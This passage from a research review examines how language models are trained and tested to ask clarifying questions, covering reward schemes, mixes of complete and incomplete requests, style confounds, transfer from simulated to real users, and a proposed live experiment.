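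A better explanation is that the training set includes the 4,680 complete requests not used in the test, along with conversations built from them. In the paper's method, a conversation that starts with a complete request ends immediately with an answer, which would teach the model to answer such requests. The paper gives no ratio of complete to vague requests. If each request appeared once in each of its three versions, a third of the opening messages would be complete.

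### Maths problems with a number removed

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, mixed complete and incomplete maths problems more explicitly. They had a language model mark the key facts in each problem from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, then removed one fact at random and had the model smooth the wording. In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses and every second glass costs 60% of the price, but the price is missing. A model that asks for the price learns that a glass costs $5 and can work out the total of $64.

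The model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It also loses 0.5 for asking a question about a complete problem and gains 0.5 for asking about an incomplete one. Suppose it solves 80% of incomplete problems after asking and 90% of complete ones. If it can still earn credit for its answer after asking about a complete problem, it should ask whenever the chance that something is missing is above 28%. If it can't, the threshold is 52%.

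The model gets the 0.5 reward for asking even if its question is useless. Wang and colleagues added these extra rewards because correct answers were rare at first, and training was slow when only correct answers were rewarded.

The table shows the effect of reinforcement learning on three small models. The two Qwen models reasoned before replying. All figures are percentages, and a needless question on a complete problem counts as a wrong answer.

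| Model | Asked, complete: before → after | Asked, incomplete: before → after | Correct, complete: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 → 5.5 | 0.7 → 92.5 | 87.8 → 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 → 5.0 | 57.8 → 99.1 | 94.6 → 92.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 → 8.0 | 0.4 → 91.4 | 64.1 → 79.2 |

The models learned to ask when a number was missing, with little loss in performance on complete problems. Qwen3-8B lost about two points on the complete problems, probably because it asked needless questions.

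Including complete problems in training doesn't guarantee this result. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the Llama model on example conversations, which also included complete problems, it asked questions on 30.9% of the complete problems and its accuracy on them fell from 64.1% to 48.6%. Training on examples doesn't penalize needless questions. Reinforcement learning afterwards lowered the rate of questions on complete problems to 12.6%.

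Wang and colleagues also filtered the incomplete problems for quality. To build the test set, they had a strong model attempt each problem 16 times. They discarded a problem if the model usually answered it straight away, which meant nothing important was missing, or if it usually succeeded after one question, which suggested that a word like "some" made the gap obvious. They also discarded problems the model never solved. For the training set, they used a smaller model and a filter that needed less compute.

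After reinforcement learning on the same number of unfiltered problems, Qwen3-1.7B asked questions on more of the complete problems. The share rose from 5.5% to 9.8% with reasoning, and from 7.7% to 12.5% without. This is probably because some unfiltered problems were labelled incomplete but were still answerable, so the model was rewarded for asking about them. Deleting information carelessly can therefore teach the model to ask unnecessary questions, which complete episodes are meant to discourage.

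Wang and colleagues don't report the ratio of complete to incomplete problems, and no published study appears to vary that ratio while keeping everything else the same. A builder could easily train copies of one model on sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the problems are incomplete, then test all of them on the same requests.

### Training on incomplete requests alone

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a 7B model from the Qwen2.5 family on incomplete requests only. They took maths and medical exam questions, removed or blurred key facts, and kept a list of what was missing. At every turn before the last, the model receives one of four rewards:

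- −2.0 for giving a final answer
- −0.8 for a question that asks about nothing on the list
- 0.8 for a question about some of the listed items
- 1.0 for a question about all of them

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one loses 1.0, and another question loses 2.0. Answering the first message directly therefore always loses 2 points, and the model never sees a request that it should answer directly.

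Zhao and colleagues checked the result on IN3, a set of agent tasks labelled either vague or clear. The untrained model asked questions on 64.7% of the vague tasks and none of the clear ones. The trained model asked on 94.1% of the vague tasks, but also on 37.5% of the clear ones. They trained another version on requests with false premises, and it asked on all the vague tasks and half the clear ones. They describe this as a conservative habit that a developer can tune.

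The test was very small, since the rates fit 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, which would mean the two trained models asked needlessly on three and four of the clear tasks. Still, the result matches the threshold's prediction for a training set with no complete requests.

Their other tests are harder to reconcile with it. On complete exam questions, with only one reply allowed, the first trained model's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.0% in maths and from 65.3% to 93.6% in medicine. A model that replied with questions would have scored badly. Practice in asking questions can't explain such a large gain in medicine, so these scores deserve some caution, but the model clearly still answered exam questions. It may ask questions mainly on open-ended tasks like those in IN3, where almost any request could be more specific.

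M R and colleagues also trained only on incomplete requests, but their models had the opposite problem and stopped asking too early. In training, the models asked one question per hidden detail. The table shows how the number of questions changed when they could decide when to stop, with a limit of twice the number of hidden details.

| Trained with | Tested with | Change in number of questions |
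|---|---|---|
| Patient users | Patient users | −1.86 |
| Patient users | Impatient users | −0.45 |
| Impatient users | Patient users | −4.78 |
| Impatient users | Impatient users | −2.27 |

The trained models recovered 7.2 to 13.3 points less of the hidden information when they could choose when to stop asking. The difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, so the models recovered less because they asked too few questions rather than worse ones.

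This is consistent with the threshold, which describes what a model learns when training rewards its choice between asking and answering. Training with a fixed number of questions gives the model no such choice. Letting the model decide when to ask during training would probably fix the early stopping, but without complete requests in the training set, it could then learn to ask every user questions.

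Wang and colleagues trained their models to decide whether to ask, but with only one round of questions. When they later allowed up to three rounds and let Qwen3-8B judge when it knew enough, its accuracy on incomplete problems rose from 85.5% to 88.7%.

### Scoring the decision itself

*Learning to Clarify* (2024; not the similarly titled paper by M R and colleagues) describes action-based contrastive self-training, which treats asking and answering as two actions. It trains the model to prefer a reply that takes the right action over one that takes the wrong one. The model therefore learns from complete requests to answer rather than ask a needless question, and from incomplete ones to ask rather than answer hastily.

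Two of the three datasets in *Learning to Clarify*, PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA, contain far more of one action than the other, so accuracy is misleading. If 90% of requests are complete, a model that never asks chooses the right action 90% of the time. The paper therefore also reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for asking and for answering. The model that never asks scores 0.95 for answering and 0 for asking, an average of 0.47. The third dataset, AmbigSQL, is balanced, so accuracy is enough.

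A test set made up mostly of vague tasks hides needless questions. On Zhao and colleagues' 25 IN3 tasks, both trained models made the right choice on 21, compared with 19 for the untrained model, even though they did worse than it on the clear tasks. *CLEAT* (2026), another method for training agents to clarify, reports asking on 85.6% of vague IN3 tasks and making the right choice on 83.95% of all tasks. Neither figure gives the rate of needless questions, which a builder needs when setting the mix of vague and clear tasks. *CLEAT* also finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ a lot in how often they choose correctly.

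### Requests that only look incomplete

Most complete requests are easy to recognise. A model can learn to answer "What is the capital of France?" without asking a clarifying question and still learn nothing about when to ask in less obvious cases.

He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, built a training set called ClariEdge with harder ones. It is for assistants that hold a conversation and may also search documents, and it has three groups:

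| Group | Examples | Share | A request from this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 967 | 28% | Asks about "this credit card" after the assistant has suggested two |
| Plainly clear | 1,800 | 51% | Asks for the capital of France |
| Clear but ambiguous-looking | 742 | 21% | Asks when "this division" is open, after naming the Northeast division |

The requests in the third group look incomplete, but the missing information is earlier in the conversation. To produce such cases, He and colleagues had a language model read conversations and write final questions that were meant to be ambiguous. People then checked every question, putting the truly ambiguous ones in the first group and the ones that the conversation settled in the third. The third group came from the hundreds of cases in which the model failed to write an ambiguous question.

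They fine-tuned small IBM models on these examples to recognise ambiguous questions and write a clarifying question. The best model classified 96.6% of the test questions correctly, more than much larger models that were given only instructions. When the third group was removed from training, accuracy dropped sharply on requests near the boundary between clear and ambiguous, even though the training data still included the plainly clear requests. This is the closest thing to a study of the training mix, and it suggests that the kind of complete request matters as well as the number.

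People also find the boundary hard to judge. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test questions and disagreed on four, all from the 20 that looked ambiguous but weren't. That one-in-five disagreement limits how accurate any model can be on this hardest group. The work covers only the choice and the wording of a question. No simulated user answered, so the work doesn't show whether better choices led to better answers.

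### Learning the style instead of the gap

If the incomplete requests in a training set are shorter than the complete ones, or if only the incomplete ones were written by a language model, the model being trained may learn to ask when a message is short or sounds machine-written, rather than when information is missing. It would score well in training and on a test built the same way, but still fail with people.

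VagueBench is vulnerable to this problem. Real users typed the complete requests, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step that rewrites them, while a language model wrote both vague versions. The fully vague versions are much shorter than the complete requests, so length alone would separate most of them. Length is a weaker cue for the intent-vague versions, which keep every detail, but machine phrasing could still identify them. The human checks don't rule this out, because the two annotators saw the complete request next to the vague one when they judged whether a question was needed.

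A control needs all four combinations of style and completeness:

| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a person | Should answer | Should ask |
| Rewritten by a language model | Should answer | Should ask |

VagueBench has only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so a model that asks because of the rewritten style gets the same score as one that asks because information is missing. To fill the bottom-left cell, a builder can put complete requests through the same rewriting step without removing anything. The top-right cell needs real incomplete requests, and Zhang and colleagues found plenty of those in the assistant's logs. If the model asks about rewritten complete requests much more often than about typed ones, it has learned to react to the style. The same test works for length, using short complete requests and long incomplete ones.

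A smaller version of the test is to put the missing details back. If the model asks a question about "Help me work on this article", the builder can add "by summarising it in five bullet points on the economic implications" and try again. If the model still asks a question, it isn't asking because details are missing.

Zhang and colleagues tested their trained models on AmbigQA, where people typed all the questions, both ambiguous and clear. Qwen3.5-27B asked on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions and Gemma3-27B on 34.4%, both up from 1.1%. Their F1 scores for the decision to ask were 26.3% and 44.7%. If about 60% of the questions are ambiguous, as in the version that Zhang, Knox and Choi used, those scores imply that Qwen also asked on about 11% of the clear questions and Gemma on about 29%. On that estimate, the models asked more often about all questions and were only slightly better than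 chance at picking the ambiguous ones.

A learned style could explain that, but so could a skill that doesn't cover both datasets, since AmbigQA's questions have several readings and VagueBench's requests lack information.

The evidence from maths is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues tested their Qwen3-8B model on MIP-MATH, a set of harder problems from which people had removed a necessary fact by hand. The model asked about 76.9% of the problems, up from 28.8%, and answered 59.6% correctly, up from 17.3%, so it must have learned more than how to recognise machine phrasing. But MIP-MATH contains no complete problems, so the test doesn't show how often the model would ask about those.

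ClariEdge comes closest to filling the bottom-left cell, because one language model wrote all the clear but ambiguous-looking questions and some of the ambiguous ones from the same instructions. The model's style is therefore little help in telling the two kinds of question it wrote apart. The match is only partial because people wrote the other ambiguous questions, which come with retrieved documents that the clear questions never have.

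Builders who delete details to make requests incomplete also end up with some that the model should still answer without asking, such as the benign tasks from Pu and colleagues' agent trials. These went through the same deletion and rewriting as the incomplete requests, and a builder can keep them as complete episodes instead of throwing them away.

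## Whether training on artificial vagueness carries over to real users

Most of the gains described so far come from tests in which one program wrote the vague request and another answered the model's questions. A model that learned to react to machine-written wording, or to exploit a cooperative simulated user, would do well on these tests but could still fail with people. The table lists four kinds of test that can check for this, from weakest to strongest.

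| Test | What is new to the model | What a pass shows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same generator | The particular requests | The model hasn't just memorised its training tasks | It may depend on the builder's wording or the simulated user's habits |
| A different dataset or simulated user | The kind of gap, or the way the user replies | The skill doesn't depend on one builder's method | Real people may leave out other things and answer differently |
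| People with an assigned task | How people word requests and answers | The model can work with what people write | The people are paid, have a clear goal and seldom leave |
| People's own requests | What users want, and whether they stay | The training helps in ordinary use | Other services and groups of users may differ |

### Held-out tasks

The VagueBench training clearly passes the weakest test. After it, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions more often, on about 90% of the held-out vague requests. Its answer score (F1) rose from 0.49 to 0.64 when only the intent was missing and from 0.38 to 0.67 when details were missing too. Its questions also got better. It recovered between 0.76 and 0.87 hidden items per turn of asking, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions.

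The training and test requests came from users of the same assistant, were rewritten the same way and used the same simulated user. Zhang and colleagues point out that this user always cooperates when a question matches, whereas people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to explain. They describe their gains as a likely upper bound.

### Different datasets

AmbigQA is a harder test. Training raised the rate of asking on its ambiguous questions from 1.1% to 16.3% for Qwen and 34.4% for Gemma. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model without this training, asked on 5.1% of them.

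Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that asking is a transferable ability. The models did ask far more often on a kind of question they had never practised on. A rate well below 90% isn't a failure in itself, since a short list of answers is often the better reply to an ambiguous factual question. But the models were only slightly better than chance at picking out the ambiguous questions, so they seem to have carried over the willingness to ask but little of the judgement about when to do it.

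Zhang and colleagues also used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a user makes bookings, such as for hotels and trains. Training raised Qwen's task completion rate from 11.4% to 24.7%, while Gemma's rate rose only from 15.1% to 17.8%. GPT-5.4 completed 39.9% of the tasks. The researchers say that completing a booking takes other abilities besides asking questions, which would explain the low scores. Gemma gained less on MultiWOZ despite asking twice as often on AmbigQA, so how often a model asks doesn't reliably indicate how much the training helps it complete tasks.

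Wu and colleagues trained a CollabLLM model only on coding conversations, then tested it on Abg-CoQA, which has ambiguous and clear questions about a passage of text. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and needlessly on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model did learn something about when to ask, but its macro F1 rose only from 53.3 to 55.1. On VagueBench, CollabLLM's training hardly raised the rate of asking, so the result depends heavily on the choice of dataset.

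In a third, less encouraging result, a model that got much better at asking about travel preferences got hardly any better at asking about other vague tasks. *UserRL* trained models in five of its environments and held back three, including one where the model has to ask about details missing from a vague task. One of the five training environments, travel booking, also requires questions about the user's preferences. The best of the four training settings raised Qwen3-4B's travel-booking score from 0.14 to 0.51. On the held-back vague tasks, the same setting raised the score only from 1.74 to 1.81 (the two environments use different scales), and the other three settings lowered it slightly. The untrained model was already close to GPT-4o's 1.90, so it had little room to improve.

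### People asked to match a photograph

M R and colleagues ran the most careful test with people, using their image-description model. They registered their plan in advance and recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. After slightly changing the session-length cut-off, which affected three people, they had 76 participants and 456 rounds.

In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image like it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. A separate program drew a single image from a description that the assistant wrote and the participant never saw. Each person did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, in random order. They earned $12 an hour and were told that a bonus depended on how well their images matched the photographs, though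 everyone received it.

Software scored the results by converting each text and image into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. The gain is the final result's similarity to the target minus the similarity of the participant's first request to the target.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
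| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 533.7 | 439.9 |

The trained model's questions helped about twice as much as the other model's, in fewer exchanges and less time. When participants answered at most one question, the two models' results did not differ significantly. The advantage was clearest when they answered three to five, which suggests that it came from the conversation. These results are good evidence that practice with a simulated user can help a model question real people.

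Training helped much less with real users than with simulated ones. In the simulated tests, it added about 0.17 to the similarity of the descriptions and 0.05 to the similarity of the images. With real users, it added 0.034 and 0.014 after adjusting for the number of questions. One reason is that the participants' long first requests left less to find out. The participants also answered only about three questions from the trained model, while the simulated requests hid about eight details each.

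The simulated users in training also behaved differently from real people. Some simulated users lost patience, but they did so at random, whatever the assistant asked. The participants stopped sooner with the trained model, and M R and colleagues suggest this was because they felt they had said enough. They may also have stopped because the questions took more effort to answer. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, but the researchers didn't ask anyone which assistant was more tiring.

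The untrained model often asked narrow yes/no questions, such as whether a toy car was in a certain position. The trained model tended to ask broader questions, with openings like "What should be included in the background". Such questions had drawn information out of the simulated user despite its disclosure rule, and they worked on people too. The comparison adjusts for the number of answers but not their length, so some of the gain may come from getting people to write more. A fixed message asking for more detail about the background, the foreground and the colours might have done nearly as well, but the study didn't test one.

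The study's design limits it in other ways. Participants had a finished photograph in front of them, so they always knew what they wanted and never changed their minds. They did not rate their satisfaction with the images, and a gain of 0.016 in similarity may be too small to notice. Both models had to ask a question at every turn until the participant stopped them, so the study tests how well they choose questions, but not whether the trained model would refrain from asking when a request was already complete.

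### People asked to write something

Writing tasks are closer to everyday use, because the writer's ideas can develop along the way. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, answered a few questions to form a rough idea, and then exchanged at least eight messages with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version.

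Of the participants who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, and with groups that small, a difference this large would arise by chance slightly more than one time in twenty. Nearly equal shares rated their document at least "good" (91.4% and 88.5%). Participants finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model and 15.6% faster than with the version told to ask questions, so telling the model to ask questions made people about 6% slower than they were with the original model. One participant complained that the version told to ask questions kept asking the same ones.

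Some participants liked the trained model's questions because they brought up things the participants had never thought of, which can't happen with a simulated user whose goal is fixed. Others said the model asked for information they had already given. Complete episodes that include the answer earlier in the conversation are meant to prevent this mistake. Because everyone had to send at least eight messages, the study can't show whether users would have tolerated the questions if they had been free to stop.

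A later study by Suh and colleagues raises doubts about the simulated user. They trained assistants that differed only in who played the user, for example a language model told to act like one or the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The fine-tuned model withheld information and wrote unclear messages more often than the prompted one. The researchers tested each assistant with simulated users and with people. The 283 participants did writing tasks like Wu and colleagues' and, at each turn, chose between replies from two assistants shown side by side.

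| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | People's choices won against the untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with the simulated user it had trained with and 12 with an unfamiliar one, but did not improve with people. This is the clearest published case of training that looks successful in simulation and fails outside it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user kept most of its gain with both simulated users and beat the untrained model with people, at a modest win rate of 58.1%.

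Suh and colleagues also tried using larger models to play the user. A larger role-playing model produced no reliable improvement in the assistant, while a larger fine-tuned one raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. A more capable model apparently writes messages that are more fluent but no more human. This matters for most builders of hidden-intent episodes, who still use a role-playing model.

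The result doesn't transfer directly to clarifying questions. The reward came from judges who rated the quality of replies and gave no credit for bringing out hidden details. Showing replies side by side also puts a question at a disadvantage because it appears next to a finished draft. CollabLLM's simulated user was a role-playing model too, yet Wu and colleagues' participants mostly preferred the resulting model. The two studies differ in their rewards, base models and rating methods, so either the reward for reaching a specific article made the difference or CollabLLM's borderline gain was partly luck.

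### Smaller tests with people

The test with people in *UserRL* is often taken as a sign that practice with simulated users carries over to real ones, because the trained models did better with people than with simulated users. In the game where the model guesses what the other player is thinking of, Qwen3-4B won 61% of games with GPT-4o as the other player and 78% with people. Qwen3-8B won 56% with GPT-4o and 78% with people. With 41 games, these differences amount to seven more wins for Qwen3-4B and nine more for Qwen3-8B.

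The reason can be seen in the logs, where GPT-4o answered yes, no or maybe, while people cooperated by giving hints, such as that an event "kind of happens in the past, but not that far". An untrained model would have benefited from those hints too, but the researchers didn't test one with people. M R and colleagues describe the test as preliminary, with five participants and a simplified protocol that could leak answers to the model. The test shows that the trained models can hold a conversation with a person, but not that training helped.

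*CollabBench* (2026) does include an untrained model. Its 15 participants did a joint task with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and both trained versions needed fewer steps than the original. The version trained without a reward for emotional tone was as efficient as the other trained version, but people found it cold and trusted it less. This is only weak evidence about asking questions, because the study was small and the training rewarded collaboration in general. It does suggest that people may dislike an assistant that extracts information efficiently.

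### People's own requests

In all of these studies with people, the researchers supplied the task or the list of topics. Suh and colleagues' WildBench results come closer to ordinary use because real users wrote the requests, but the assistant adds only one reply to a recorded conversation, so no user can answer any question it asks.

A company that runs an assistant could do the full test on its own traffic, and might already train its models on deliberately incomplete tasks. Outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether companies do such training. The commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely asked about vague requests, so if their makers used this kind of training, either it had little effect on VagueBench results or other training cancelled it out. Newer models may behave differently.

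### Reasons for doubt, and how far the studies answer them

People misread questions, answer half of them, or reply with a complaint. In the planning tasks that used human players, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it. Participants in the picture study gave the trained model longer, less hesitant answers, but they were paid to match a picture in front of them. A better reason to expect the training to carry over is that builders can train models to handle bad answers. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulated user withheld information and wrote ambiguous messages, and practice with it helped more than practice with a polite one.

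Task builders remove details at random or by importance, while people tend to omit what seems obvious to them. The picture study is the best evidence that the training carries over despite this difference, because participants wrote their own requests, and so made their own omissions, and the trained model still helped. The gain was smaller, perhaps partly because of the mismatch. But people are unusually thorough when they describe a photograph to a stranger. Someone who types six words to an assistant they use every day will leave out much more, and probably different kinds of things.

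*People don't yet know what they want, or change their minds.* The photograph rules this out by design. The writing studies allow it, and one participant's comment that CollabLLM made them think of new things hints that questions can help people who are still deciding. But neither study separated those cases from the rest, so it remains doubtful whether the training carries over to tasks like design, shopping and planning.

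*Real users may leave.* A simulated user who stops answering still gets a final result, which the reward then scores. A real user may close the window, and neither the reward nor any of these studies counts that as a failure. Paying participants hides the problem, because people who want their money will answer a third question that they would otherwise ignore. This seems the most serious of the four doubts, because the builder has to guess how much each question puts users off when setting its penalty.

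Another limitation, separate from simulation, is that none of the tests with people gave participants complete requests and counted the models' needless questions. The evidence that trained models can tell when not to ask therefore comes entirely from artificial datasets, and the results on AmbigQA were poor.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The decisive experiment would test a working assistant with consenting users who need their requests answered. The obvious design is to give half of them the trained model and compare how many in each group get what they wanted, but this would take many conversations. Suppose the trained model asks a question on about 20% of requests, and asking raises success on those from 50% to 60%. If overall success is about 60%, it rises by only 2 points, and each group needs about 9,300 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

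A better design compares only the requests where the trained model would ask a question. The model drafts a reply to every request before the user sees anything. When the draft is a question, the system randomly sends either that question or a direct answer. Because the other requests no longer dilute the 10-point difference, about 390 conversations per group are enough to detect it. If the model asks a question on 20% of requests, the two groups need about 3,900 requests in total, which a popular assistant receives very quickly.

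The direct answers in the comparison should also come from a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on complete tasks, since any extra training might improve the answers. A third group should get questions from a model that was instructed to ask them but not trained to, because that is simpler than training. Adding this group would bring the total to about 5,900 requests.

Afterwards, users would say whether the result was what they wanted and, if not, what was wrong with it. Anyone who left before getting an answer would count as a failure. Users who got direct answers could also report whether the answer had relied on a wrong assumption, which would show how often a question would have been unnecessary. If 80% of them were happy with the answer, the trained model would be asking four users an unnecessary question for every one it helped.

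If people who were asked the question did better, even counting those who left, the training would have carried over to real users. If they did worse because too many left, the model might still be asking good questions, but the builder would have set the penalty for asking too low. If the untrained model with instructions did just as well, the training would have been unnecessary, however well the trained model did on held-out tasks.
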